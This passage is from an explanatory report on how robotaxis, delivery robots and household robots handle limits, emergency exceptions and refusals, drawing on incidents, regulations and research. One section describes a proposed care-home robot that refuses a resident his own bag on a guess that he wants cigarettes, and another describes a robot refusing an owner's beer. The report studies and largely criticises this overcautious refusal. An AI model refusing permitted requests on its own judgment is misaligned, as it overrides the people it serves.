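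4. **Arrange the onward ride.** If the first car has broken down, another robotaxi will do. If the area is closed to robotaxis but open to other traffic, support should book a human-driven car or an accessible van, and let the rider wait inside the robotaxi if that is safe. If the area is closed to everyone, the agent should say so and offer a ride somewhere else. Telling the rider to open a competitor's app is acceptable only if they would rather make their own arrangements.

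5. **Settle the fare without waiting for a complaint.** A rider whom the operator leaves short of the destination should get an automatic full refund, even if the car covered most of the distance. If the operator pays for a second car that completes the journey, it can fairly keep the original fare, since the rider has arrived at the agreed price. If the rider ended the trip for their own reasons, the operator can charge for the distance driven.

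## Emergencies: when to make an exception

An emergency is the best reason a rider can have for asking an operator to lift a limit. The operator can make up for a shortened trip with a refund and another car, but not for minutes lost while a passenger isn't breathing. But anyone can claim an emergency, and staff may have only seconds to judge the claim.

A sick passenger, an attack from outside the car and a disaster such as a wildfire need different rules. When a passenger is sick, the car can usually still move, and someone has to decide where it should go. In an attack, people surrounding the car often keep it from moving. In a wildfire, hundreds of riders may want the same exception at once, on roads that don't have room for them all.

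### A sick passenger in a moving car

In its January 2026 filing, Waymo promises that its support agents will help quickly when a rider reports a medical problem or the agents notice one. They will call 911 if an ambulance needs to come to the car, and after a collision they ask whether anyone is hurt. Riders can also call 911 from the app. TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* adds that Waymo has a team of U.S.-based specialists who coordinate with first responders. Amazon's Zoox robotaxis have an emergency call button above the passengers.

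Waymo does not specify whether the car should keep driving while the agent calls 911, or whether the agent may send the car to a nearer hospital. A rider can change the destination, but someone having a stroke may be unable to. An ambulance crew also needs to know whether the car will wait for them.

On 8 December 2025, a woman gave birth in a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* (Har, 2025) reports that rider support detected "unusual activity", called to check on her and alerted 911. The car arrived at the hospital before emergency services reached it.

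The woman who gave birth needed no exception because she had already booked a ride to the hospital. But a rule that every car must stop and wait for an ambulance in a medical emergency would have delayed her. Her case is weak evidence about other emergencies, such as heart attacks. The right choice between driving to the hospital and waiting for an ambulance depends on how long each would take.

### Continue, divert or meet an ambulance

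Suppose a rider falls ill 12 minutes from the hospital they booked and seven minutes from another emergency department. An ambulance could reach the car in eight minutes if it stopped now, or in five if the two vehicles drove towards each other. The crew would treat the patient for ten minutes and then take five to drive to the nearer hospital. A patient who arrives by robotaxi would wait two minutes at the door for treatment. All these times are invented, and they give the following results:

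| Choice | First treatment | Arrival at hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the booked hospital | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Divert to the nearer hospital | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Stop and wait for the ambulance | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Drive to meet the ambulance | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |

If the robotaxi meets the ambulance, the patient gets treatment four minutes sooner than if it diverts to a hospital, but reaches the hospital 13 minutes later. The better choice depends on what is wrong with the patient. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline, which an ambulance crew can give at the roadside. Someone with a stab wound to the chest may need a surgeon. A stroke patient needs a hospital that can scan and treat them, and the nearest one may not be able to.

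Cardiac arrest is the hardest case because even five minutes without chest compressions is a long time. A companion should start them at once while a dispatcher gives instructions by phone. Compressions are very difficult to do on the back seat of a moving car, so the car should stop, ideally somewhere with a defibrillator.

The two minutes at the hospital door may be too short. A taxi driver can run inside and fetch a nurse, but an unconscious passenger in a robotaxi may sit outside until somebody notices. If that took ten minutes, treatment after diverting would start at minute 17, later than with any other choice in the table. Whoever diverts the car must also phone the hospital and make sure staff come out to meet it.

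More generally, diverting brings treatment sooner than stopping if

d + w < a

where d is the drive to the hospital, w the wait at the door and a the time the ambulance needs to reach the car. In the example, 7 + 2 is more than 8, so stopping is slightly quicker. If the ambulance needed 12 minutes, diverting would be quicker for both treatment and arrival.

Ambulance response times vary within a city. In Austin-Travis County EMS's *FY26 Q2 Incident and Response Data*, ambulances met the response-time target on about 66 per cent of the most urgent calls in one district and 91 per cent in another. A fixed rule in the car's software would therefore be wrong for some districts. The 911 dispatcher knows where the ambulances are and can ask about symptoms, so the dispatcher should decide whether the passenger waits for an ambulance or goes to hospital in the car. The operator's agent should share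 the car's live location and change its destination as needed.

The agent may have to lift a limit to do this. If the nearer hospital is just outside the service area but inside the approved domain, the car should be allowed to go there. It should still obey the speed limit, since driving a third faster would save less than two of the seven minutes.

### Passengers who are only asleep

Most passengers who look seriously ill to a support agent turn out to be asleep. Austin recorded 99 calls about "sleepers" in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Roger Patterson, a commander with the county's ambulance service. He told city council members in April 2026 that only about 3 per cent of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Officials at a public meeting in Austin said San Francisco had 250 such calls in 2025.

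If the agent can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Patterson objected that this ties up crews who might be needed elsewhere.

When the chance of needing a crew is 3 per cent, there are about 32 false alarms for every real emergency. On a simple calculation, sending a crew is worthwhile if finding a patient does more than 32 times as much good as a wasted call-out does harm. Saving someone from a cardiac arrest seems to meet that threshold easily, unless the wasted call-out delays help for another patient who is just as ill. A sensor that could detect breathing would help both the crews and people who are only asleep.

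A cautious response may also come too late. Ditto Kasendar, a Los Angeles rider, fell asleep on a six-minute trip, and firefighters woke him nearly an hour after it had ended. A Waymo agent had repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers before calling 911. He was unharmed, but a passenger who had stopped breathing would have died long before the door opened. An operator could allow two or three minutes for a response and, if the passenger is visibly breathing, send a nearby employee as well as calling 911.

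Austin's 3 per cent comes from cases in which staff raised the alarm about people who had not answered, so it does not apply directly to a button that riders press. But a button would have a similar problem, because genuine emergencies are rare among all rides. Suppose one ride in 20,000 involves an emergency in which lifting a limit would help, and the rider always presses the button. Suppose one in 1,000 of the other riders also presses it, by mistake, in a panic or to get home faster. In 100,000 rides, there would be five genuine presses and about 100 others, so fewer than 5 per cent would be genuine.

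An agent can improve these odds by talking to the rider. If the agent recognises 90 per cent of the genuine cases and accepts 5 per cent of the false ones, about half of the accepted claims will be genuine. That is still poor grounds for running a red light. Riders would probably also make more false claims once they learned that the button got them through traffic.

The button should immediately do things that cause little harm if the claim is false, such as calling 911, sharing the car's location and offering a new destination. It should never unlock higher speeds on the rider's word alone. If it did, the car would make about 20 needless fast trips for each one that helped a patient, based on the figures above.

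### When attackers hold the car in place

In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home through San Francisco when a man stepped in front of their Waymo. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). The attack lasted about six minutes.

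The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. Support said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and told the passengers they would be fine with the doors locked. Fulop thought it was too dangerous to run because the man was trying the doors. Bystanders began cheering the attacker on, which distracted him. When he moved far enough away, the car drove off.

On 9 May, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson in the same city. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed put while they climbed on it and smashed its windows. *Incident 1599* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reports that support declined Watson's request to move the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that he was trapped for about ten minutes and was in the front passenger seat as the windscreen shattered.

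Neither account suggests a fault in the driving software. A robotaxi stops for people close to it to avoid hitting them, so an attacker can keep it there by standing still. The passengers can't drive the car away, and in most cases Waymo's remote staff can't either.

Staying put can be reasonable. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, told The New York Times that five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. He felt safe inside, and thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. The men left after about five minutes. In 2024, after a man tried to cover a Waymo's sensors, the company advised the passengers to stay inside during an attack unless they urgently needed to get out.

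None of these passengers reported a serious physical injury, although Watson reported a possible cut from the glass and sought therapy. But these cases are too few to show that locked doors are enough, and a car with a broken window protects its passengers much less. Fulop said he would avoid the service at night unless Waymo changed its policy.

Waymo could perhaps have freed Fulop under a narrower rule that kept the car stopped only when someone was in its path, rather than whenever someone was nearby. Fulop said the man alternated between windows. If this left the road in front clear for a few seconds at a time, the car might have had several chances to leave.

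Moving the car is dangerous because someone beside it can easily end up under it. A person pulling at a rear door may fall in front of the back wheel, and moving Watson's car could have dragged the man holding its bumper. ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* mentions a woman trapped under a Cruise robotaxi after a human driver hit her and knocked her into its path.

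Low speed reduces this danger but makes escape harder. At three miles an hour, a car can stop in about a foot once it brakes, but an attacker can keep up on foot. The car has to speed up to get away, and it can't safely do that until everyone is clear.

A defensible exception would therefore be narrow. If someone is breaking the glass or trying to get in, the car may move past a person standing beside it, as long as nobody is touching it and the way ahead or behind is clear. It should start at walking pace and brake automatically if anyone steps into its path. This might have shortened Fulop's six minutes. It would not have helped Watson while the man held on to the car, and attackers who knew the rule could still block the car by standing at both ends.

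Should a robotaxi ever push through attackers who are blocking its way? A human driver in fear of death might push through and later plead self-defence. The Autopian, a car website, asks whether anyone can reasonably apply the legal standards for self-defence to a machine. An attacker has a weaker claim to protection than a passer-by, but software may not be able to tell him from a bystander trying to pull him away. A rider could also claim the exception to get through a picket line.

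Giving the decision to a call-centre worker may not solve the problem. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Gazetteer, a San Francisco news site, that an ordinary agent would probably not understand the scene in time to help the rider. He suggested that a team of crisis specialists with full driving control might do better, but warned that the industry was not ready to answer the questions of responsibility this would raise.

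The ban on deliberate contact should stay until an operator has such a team and has tested it. Fire is the hardest case for this position because passengers can't stay in a burning car, and refusing to move may kill them if attackers also block the doors. An operator that keeps the ban should at least practise getting people out of a surrounded car while on the phone with the police.

A robotaxi can give some kinds of help with almost no risk to others. Waymo can play a message outside the car telling attackers to stop because the authorities are on their way. It also told its regulator in January that riders might be able to sound the horn from the screen or app, but Watson said he could not honk in May. The video from the car might show whether the car ever had a clear way out, but Waymo has refused to give him the video.

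### Wildfires and other disasters

Waymo's plans for unsafe situations outside the car cover natural disasters. Its first protection is to route cars away from danger. A Waymo team runs exercises, and the company says it is exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers. But it does not describe a procedure for driving people out of a disaster.

Keeping cars away from an emergency protects the cars and riders who are not yet in danger, but it doesn't help a family whose street is already full of smoke. Suppose five family members run to a robotaxi with four passenger seats. The nearest shelter is outside the service area, and a police officer is waving traffic through a red light on the only road out.

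The operator can lift the service boundary if the shelter is inside the approved domain. The limit of four riders is harder to waive. Normally a fifth person must take another car, but if no other car is coming, a slow ride without a seat belt is probably safer than staying near the flames. An agent should be able to allow a fifth rider when an official confirms the danger, as long as the car drives slowly. That rider should still stay out of the driver's seat, where they could touch the controls.

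A robotaxi doesn't need an exception from its operator to pass a red light when a police officer waves it through, because the officer's directions take priority over the signal. But getting the car to follow those directions can be difficult. During the shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, four or five Waymo vehicles queued at an intersection with ambulances behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the Waymos on while the lights went through several cycles, the Austin Chronicle reports. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff.

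A fleet's behaviour in a disaster also affects people who aren't using it. In July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to the state that driverless cars had become stuck in traffic lanes by the end of the 4 July fireworks and brought traffic to a standstill. He called on companies to "prove it before you deploy it". After the power cut of December 2025, the city reported to the California Public Utilities Commission three events in which driverless cars had directly affected the fire department's response.

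An exception that is harmless when one car makes it may be dangerous when hundreds do. If 500 robotaxis took the same road out of a suburb and stopped, each occupying 25 feet, they would fill about 2.4 miles of one lane. An operator should work with the officials running the evacuation to decide how many cars to send, and should put people who can't leave by other means first. Only those officials can let a car into an avoidance area.

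### The illegal U-turn to a hospital

Slavkovik and colleagues describe a version of the illegal U-turn in which the passenger needs to reach a hospital. The taxi refuses, and the passenger forces it to turn. Needing a hospital is a much better reason to turn than an empty street, and the law sometimes excuses people who break a rule for reasons like this.

Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity. It usually requires that the danger was serious and immediate, that the person had no reasonable lawful alternative, and that breaking the law did not create a greater danger than it prevented. The person generally can't rely on the defence if they caused the emergency.

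The hospital trip will often fail the requirement that there be no lawful alternative. If the next legal turn is 300 yards ahead, driving there and back at 25 miles an hour adds about 50 seconds. The passenger could also call an ambulance. If they are so ill that a 50-second delay might kill them, they probably need treatment before the car can reach the hospital. The illegal turn would also still endanger oncoming traffic.

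The necessity defence also fits robotaxis poorly because a court normally considers what one person did in one emergency. An operator that programs its cars to make illegal U-turns whenever a rider mentions a hospital is setting a policy for thousands of trips. Many of those riders would not have a real emergency, so the operator could hardly argue that each turn was necessary.

California has a narrower exception for people who supervise cars during testing. A March 2024 version of the California Code of Regulations requires test drivers to obey traffic law except when the safety of the car's occupants or other road users requires otherwise. An early draft of the state's new rules, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a similar exception for remote drivers and assistants. Both texts leave the judgement to trained staff rather than passengers.

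The operator would also have to account for an illegal turn, and the passenger's insistence would be a poor explanation. Police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025, but state law did not allow them to ticket it. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours, according to Inside Global Tech.

A U-turn away from a fire is much easier to justify. If flames block the road and there is no legal turn before them, the car has no lawful way out. Its cameras can show the fire and an empty road behind, so the decision doesn't depend on the rider's word. A trained agent should be able to approve the turn if the software finds the path clear. The car must still turn quickly so that it doesn't block emergency vehicles. Waymo told CBS News that the car that blocked an ambulance in Austin was making a U-turn to get out of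 the way.

### Who may bend which limit

The following procedure uses proposed time limits, which an operator would have to test in drills:

1. **At once:** Connect the rider to an emergency agent and offer a direct 911 call on the same screen. Don't ask for proof. The car continues to drive lawfully unless the rider asks to stop.
2. **Within 15 seconds:** The agent establishes whether the danger is inside the car, outside it or across the whole area. If someone is ill, the agent asks whether they are awake and breathing.
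3. **Within 30 seconds:** For an illness, the agent brings in the 911 dispatcher to choose between continuing, diverting and meeting an ambulance. For an attack, the agent calls the police, uses the horn and loudspeaker, and looks for a clear way out. For a disaster, the agent follows the evacuation plan agreed with officials.
4. **If a limit is in the way:** The agent checks who may lift it, using the table below, and records the reason. The exception ends when the danger does.

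| Limit | May it bend? | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked destination | Yes | The rider, or the dispatcher if the rider is too ill | At once |
| Service area, inside the approved domain | Yes | Emergency agent | 30 seconds |
| Ban on stopping at a particular kerb | Yes, if the stop endangers nobody | Driving software | At once |
| Four-rider limit | Only to escape a greater danger | Emergency agent, with an official's confirmation | One minute |
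| Ban on a U-turn or on crossing a solid line | Only if it blocks the way out of visible danger and the path is clear | Emergency agent, after a check by the software | 15 seconds |
| Distance from people beside the car | Only in an attack, and never if anyone is touching the car | Emergency agent, with automatic braking | Five seconds from a clear gap |
| Red light | Only when an officer directs traffic through it | The officer | At once |
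| Speed limit | No | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Approved domain | No | Nobody during the trip, so send an ambulance or a human driver | Call at once |
| Avoidance area | Only with official permission | The officials in charge | As they direct |

The agent must be able to make these decisions without asking a manager, and must have practised making them. The operator must also verify the identity of anyone who calls claiming to be a police officer or dispatcher.

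The procedure will fail if nobody answers. During the December 2025 power cut, San Francisco's emergency managers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and were repeatedly put on hold, according to Hoodline's *When Waymo's Safest Feature Becomes a Trap* (2026). People had to move 64 of the cars. If 500 riders called 50 agents at once and each call took three minutes, the last riders would wait 27 minutes for an answer.

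In a disaster, the operator should therefore approve exceptions for a whole area instead of call by call. Once officials confirm a wildfire, the operator could let cars leave the service area along the evacuation routes and send the new destinations to every affected car. Riders who still need an agent, such as the family with a fifth passenger, would then have a much shorter queue.

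## Delivery and household robots: routes, recipients and physical tasks

A delivery robot can abandon a trip without stranding anyone. The usual harm is a cold meal, so its operator can refuse more readily than a robotaxi company can. But it has no passenger to report a problem, and the customer may be a mile away. The people closest to the robot are strangers who never agreed to deal with it, and some of them will ask it to do things.

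Household robots have arms and, like delivery robots, carry no passengers. A person may ask one to enter a room or to lift, carry or hand over an object, and that object is often the main danger.

### Where a delivery robot may travel

American rules vary by state and city. Clemens (2026) explains in *States Should Learn from China on Sidewalk Delivery Robots*, which argues for wider deployment, that pavement robots fall outside federal motor vehicle safety law. Florida's statute, *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (Florida Senate, 2025), lets the robots use pavements and crossings but otherwise keeps them off the road. They must yield to pedestrians and may not carry hazardous materials, and a human operator must control or monitor them.

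Florida cities can't ban delivery robots or limit their number, so Coral Gables, near Miami, regulated their behaviour. According to the Miami Herald's *Changes are coming for the food delivery robots in Coral Gables*, the city set a speed limit of 7 miles an hour and barred robots from loitering for more than 30 minutes unless they are collecting or delivering food. It gave the operator, Serve Robotics, six months to comply.

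Serve preferred 8 miles an hour. Its trips are typically under 1.5 miles, and the lower limit adds about a minute and a half over that distance. That delay seems worth accepting when the people sharing the pavement walk at about 3 miles an hour.

Miami-Dade County also considered speed limits and restrictions on idling and operating areas, as Cabrera (2026) reports in *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*. The plan had stalled by December because it would have cost more than its fees brought in, which county code prohibits, according to Miami Today's *Cost barriers bury food delivery robot regulations* (2026).

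Jackson, Wyoming, went furthest when its council voted unanimously in February 2025 to prohibit delivery robots on the town's pavements, streets and pathways (Buckrail, *Town Council prohibits automated delivery robots*). A ban like this is easy to implement because the software needs only the town boundary. Coral Gables' duty to yield is much harder to implement, since the robot has to detect each pedestrian and predict where they are going.

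Many cities grant only temporary permission. Chicago's pilot runs until May 2027, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago leaders speak out after delivery robots cause damage*. Los Angeles can end a permit at any time and give the operator 10 business days to remove its fleet, under LADOT's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021). An operator's map therefore needs an expiry date for each permission, so that the robots automatically stop accepting orders in that city when the permission expires.

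In Britain, pavement robots probably count as mechanically propelled vehicles, but no court has tested whether using them is legal, according to a minister's letter, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*. Robots already run in some towns, although the government told Parliament in May 2026 that it had approved none of these operations (Parallel Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026). In July it announced plans for trials and promised detailed public consultation before any permanent rules (UK Parliament, *Delivery Services*, 2026).

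### An address outside the zone

The operator should check an address before the restaurant starts cooking. A distance limit alone is not enough. Delivery robots in the Los Angeles area work within a two-mile radius, according to Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026*, but a home 1.4 miles away in a straight line might be two miles away by pavement. In Florida, a home on a street with no pavement would be out of reach at any distance.

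If the address fails the check, the app should offer a human courier at a stated price. It can also offer a meeting point at the edge of the zone, as long as the customer chooses it before paying, since a robot waiting three streets away doesn't help someone who ordered delivery because of a broken leg.

A route can also fail during the trip, for example when a car parks across a dropped kerb. The robot should look for another crossing, and if there isn't one, the operator should send a courier to collect the food from the robot. The customer should get a refund if the meal arrives too late to eat. With medicine, a late refusal can do real harm, so the operator should have a courier available before it accepts the order.

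### Age-restricted goods and locked doors

Recipients open a delivery robot with an app or a delivery code, as the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center explains in its *Personal Delivery Devices (PDDs) Legislative Tracker (Version 1.0)*. A code shows that someone has the customer's phone, but a 15-year-old can borrow a phone. For alcohol or tobacco, a sensible procedure would be:

1. **At the order:** Check that local law allows a robot to deliver the item, and verify the customer's age and identity. If the law requires a face-to-face check, send a courier.
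2. **When packing:** Put restricted goods in a separate locked compartment. With only one lid, the robot can't hand over the pizza and keep the wine.
3. **At the door:** Have a remote employee compare the recipient's face with their identity document over video before unlocking the compartment. The employee should also refuse if the recipient seems drunk.
4. **If the check fails:** Release the rest of the order, take the restricted goods back and refund them.

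A delivery robot should stop at the street door of a locked building unless the building's manager has agreed to let it in. The customer's invitation isn't enough, because the hallway also belongs to the neighbours, and a door code stored on the operator's servers would put them all at risk if it leaked. The app should explain this before the customer orders.

On arrival, the robot should message the customer and wait to one side of the entrance for a stated time, perhaps ten minutes. The robot should stay outside even if a resident holds the door open. If a customer can't come down, the operator should send a human courier from the start, at no extra charge if the building is inside its advertised zone.

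### When a passer-by asks the robot to move

A pedestrian needs no special authority to ask a robot to get out of the way. Florida law already requires the robot to yield. But Rhonda Anderson, the vice mayor of Coral Gables, complained that robots there blocked the pavement and did not move aside for disabled people. One of the city's commissioners, however, said that robots had stopped to let him cross, the Miami Herald reports.

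Serve's representative said that a robot that can't move aside quickly will stop while a remote supervisor decides what to do next. Stopping is often the low-risk option for a car, but Anderson pointed out that it may be the problem on a pavement, because a person in a wheelchair may have to back up to get past the robot.

Where a robot stops can determine whether a wheelchair can get past. Serve's robots often travel in the middle of the pavement to keep clear of car doors and people stepping in from the street. A two-foot-wide robot that stops in the middle of a five-foot pavement leaves 18 inches on each side, which is too narrow for a wheelchair. If it stops against one edge, it leaves three feet, which is usually enough. So it should move to one edge as soon as it detects someone approaching, without waiting to be asked.

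Passers-by should be able to make a robot give way, but they shouldn't be able to take control of it:

| Request from a passer-by | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| Stop, or move aside | Comply at once |
| Back up so that a wheelchair can pass | Comply if the way behind is clear |
| Stop waiting outside a shop | Move to another legal waiting place nearby |
| Go into the road | Refuse, and pull into a driveway or against a wall |
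| Open the lid | Refuse, and connect the person to the operator |
| Follow someone indoors | Refuse |

Some people will abuse this by making the robot move for fun. That wastes a few minutes of the operator's time, which is a much smaller harm than trapping a wheelchair user behind a robot that ignores strangers. If the robot can't move, it should announce that it has called a supervisor. Florida also requires each robot to display a device number and the operator's contact details, so a pedestrian can complain about a particular machine.

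### Hot, heavy and sharp objects at home

The robotics company 1X opened orders for a household humanoid, NEO, in October 2025. At launch, the company ruled out having NEO handle hot, heavy or sharp objects, and let owners mark rooms as no-go zones. A remote employee can guide NEO through a chore it hasn't learned, so marking a bedroom as a no-go zone also keeps the employee from seeing inside it.

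Bans on carrying hot or sharp objects are crude, but they suit a new machine. A robot that isn't allowed to carry anything hot will refuse a pan of boiling oil even if it hasn't noticed a toddler nearby. But these bans also rule out useful tasks that could be done safely. A robot clearing the table has to leave the steak knives, and one that refuses every hot object can't bring a cup of tea to someone who is ill in bed. It could still bring the cup and tea bag, and leave the kettle to somebody else.

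A household robot should give its weight limit as a number rather than just call an object "heavy", and it may need to give separate limits for lifting and carrying. 1X advertised that its NEO robot could lift about 70 kilograms but carry only 25. An owner who has watched the robot lift a heavy box may reasonably assume that it can carry the box upstairs.

Rooms need a different kind of rule because more than one person may live in the house. The buyer can sensibly bar the robot from the garage, but a lodger or a teenager should be able to bar it from their own bedroom, even if the buyer tells it to go in. If a child asks the robot to fetch something from an adult's room that is off limits, it should refuse and offer to call that adult.

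### A crate above the rated load

Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation included a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. Suppose the crate weighs 32 kilograms and the robot, which has wheels and two arms, is rated to carry 25.

The robot first checks the weight on the crate's label. If there is no label, or the supervisor disputes it, the robot can pull upwards with slowly increasing force and stop at 25 kilograms, its rated limit. If the crate is still on the floor at that point, it is too heavy for the robot to lift.

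If the robot were stronger than its rating and tried anyway, it could drop the crate or tip over.

If the robot holds the crate by pressing a flat hand against each side, each hand must press with a force of at least

F = mg / 2μ

where m is the crate's mass, g is gravity and μ is the friction between hand and crate. The robot tips forwards if it brakes harder than

a = g(Mb − md) / (MH + mh)

where M is the robot's mass, b is how far its centre of mass lies behind the front wheels, d is how far the crate's centre of mass lies in front of them, and H and h are the heights of the two centres. Take an 80-kilogram robot with μ = 0.5, b = 0.25 metres, d = 0.3, H = 0.5 and h = 1. These invented figures give:

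| | 25 kg load | 32 kg crate | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force needed from each hand | 245 newtons | 314 newtons | Presses with up to 280 |
| Braking that tips the robot | 1.9 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | Brakes at 1.6 in an emergency stop |

The robot can't grip the crate firmly enough, so it will probably drop it. Better gloves might fix that, but the robot could then lift the crate, roll off steadily, and fall over only when somebody stepped in front of it and it braked. A successful trial lift would therefore be little evidence that the robot could carry the crate safely.

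The supervisor should not be able to overrule the refusal by accepting liability, because the refusal protects other people. Slavkovik and colleagues note that an industrial robot working beyond its specifications becomes unreliable and may endanger workers. The safety margin in the robot's rating is there for worn brakes and wet floors, and a load that uses it up leaves none for those conditions. This holds even if the supervisor knows that the robot has carried 32 kilograms before. If the supervisor says that the crate is half empty, the robot should test the weight again.

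The supervisor presumably wants the crate moved and doesn't much care who carries it, so the robot can offer to fetch a dolly, a low platform on wheels. To load the crate, the robot could raise one edge and hold it up while the supervisor slides the dolly underneath by its handle, keeping their fingers clear. Raising one edge of an evenly packed crate takes about half its weight, or 16 kilograms, which is within the robot's rating. If the crate has to go onto a high shelf, a dolly won't help, and the robot should suggest unpacking the crate or using a lift.

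### Mohammed's bag

A robot in a care home may have to guess why someone wants an object. The 2023 Roboethics Challenge at ICRA, a large robotics conference, addressed this problem. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) covers requests for medication, wallets, knives and other residents' medical records. Its main example is Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home bans. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes.

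Their method, which borrows from the training of guide dogs, has five steps:

1. **Global objectives:** The robot has standing aims, here the residents' health and safety.
2. **Local objectives:** It works out what the person wants now. Mohammed wants to relax.
3. **Plan recognition:** It infers how he means to do it. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, he insists on the bag, and it concludes that he wants to smoke.
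4. **Consistency check:** It compares this plan with the standing aims and finds a conflict with his health.
5. **Mediation:** It declines and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

The wording of the refusal depends on who is asking. The robot might tell a visitor only that the home does not allow smoking, while Mohammed, who has depression, gets a gentler reply because a blunt one could make it worse. Paster and colleagues also point out that a full explanation can reveal private information about a resident.

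The entry is a proposal, and the team had no results to report. They suggested testing it in simulation and in a video game with one player as the resident and another as the robot. They acknowledged that it assumes Mohammed shares the robot's concern for his health, when he may prefer to smoke. It also gives no guidance for several people with conflicting wishes, such as a nurse who wants the bag fetched and a daughter who doesn't. They noted too that the robot may be wrong about what is in the bag, which might hold a phone.

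Mohammed's insistence on the bag is weak evidence that he wants cigarettes. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that he does, and that if so he will insist 90 per cent of the time. If he wants his phone instead, gum is no substitute, so he might insist 80 per cent of the time. After he insists, the chance that he wants cigarettes rises only to about 33 per cent. Before refusing him his own bag, the robot should at least ask what he needs from it.

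The home's rule forbids smoking there, but carrying a bag across a room does not break it, even if he wants the cigarettes. The robot could bring the bag and remind him of the rule. The case for refusing is much stronger if he has lit a cigarette indoors before, since a fire or smoke could harm other residents. Staff should decide in advance whether the robot should refuse, and tell him.

### A beer for someone with a drinking problem

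Slavkovik and colleagues discuss a household robot that refuses to bring its owner a beer because the owner is an alcoholic. They rank several of their examples by how acceptable it is for a person to reject the refusal. The beer ranks near the top, just below a spill that another robot will mop up. Under their scheme, the owner can insist after a dialogue about the norm.

There is a good case for the robot bringing him the beer if he insists. He is an adult in his own home, the beer is legal, and the harm falls mostly on him. If he can walk, he can fetch it himself. Refusing someone who can't walk would keep him from getting it, and would subject disabled people to a level of control that their neighbours don't face.

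But respect for choice relies on the ability to choose, which addiction weakens. The same man may have asked his family last week to help him stop. A care home also owes its residents a duty of care that a shop selling beer does not. Refusing can also be dangerous, because a heavy drinker who stops suddenly can have withdrawal seizures. A robot that counts bottles, diagnoses a drinking problem and cuts off the supply could do serious harm.

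The owner should decide beforehand, while sober and ideally with his doctor, how the robot handles his requests for alcohol. He could instruct it to refuse them, name someone for it to call, and delay any change to these instructions by 24 hours. If he then asked for a beer on a bad evening, the robot would be following his own decision by refusing. It should not give the reason in front of guests.

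Without such an instruction, a household robot should bring the beer unless he is barely conscious or in other immediate danger, in which case it should call for help. A relative who paid for the robot shouldn't be able to add a secret ban. In a care home, the decision belongs in the resident's care plan. Staff should agree on that plan with him or, if he lacks the capacity to decide, with whoever may legally decide for him.

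## Telling the user why, and what to do instead

For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi riders in China. One waited half an hour for a car before the app cancelled the order without giving a reason. The cancellation may well have been justified, but the rider couldn't tell whether to order again or find a taxi. Another rider complained that the car always seemed to give the same explanation, that the traffic situation was "a bit complex".

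The riders wanted something more specific. After a sudden stop, one wanted the car to tell him what it had detected and ask whether he would like a different route. Another wanted to know how many minutes until the car could move. All 18 interviewees were under 30, so the interviews are a poor guide to what older passengers want, but these requests are hardly unique to young people.

### What a useful refusal contains

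A refusal should answer five questions:

1. What exactly can't the robot do?
2. What is the true reason?
3. How long will the limit last? If nobody knows, when will the user get an update?
4. What is the nearest thing the robot can do instead?
5. How can the user reach a person?

Explaining a refusal matters most when the user can fix the cause. Tesla warns that a Cybercab may pull over or cancel a ride if it detects that someone is wearing a seat belt improperly. A rider who learns only that the ride has ended may order another car and make the same mistake.

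The Cybercab's doors are a better example. If the car detects an obstruction, it doesn't open the door automatically, and the "Open" icon changes to "Hold to Open". The rider can see from the label what to do next, but it would be more useful if it also identified the obstruction, such as a lamp post or a cyclist.

An accurate reason doesn't help a rider who can't understand it. One of Deng and He's riders saw "sensor lost" on the dashboard and had no idea what it meant.

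Slavkovik and colleagues set a much higher standard. They distinguish an explanation of a decision from a justification, which must also show why the machine could not have decided otherwise. Justifying a refusal on safety grounds would need a safety analysis, and justifying one based on a norm would need both the norm and the reason it exists. Passengers are unlikely to want to read a safety analysis at the kerb, so the operator should keep it on file for disputes. The reason for a norm can often be given in a few words, such as "buses need this lane".

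### One vague notice, rewritten for three cases

Suppose an app shows the same notice for every refusal: "We can't complete your request right now." These versions would be more useful:

| Case | Better notice |
|---|---|
| Closed zone | "We can't take you to the restaurant. The fire department has closed the four blocks around it until at least 9.10 p.m. because of a gas leak. Please don't walk into the area. We can take you somewhere else now, or message you when the street reopens. Tap Support to speak to a person." |
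| Illegal stop | "The car can't stop here because buses need this lane until 7 p.m. It will stop outside the pharmacy in about 15 seconds, a two-minute walk from here. Tap Options for a stop with less walking, or Support to speak to a person." |
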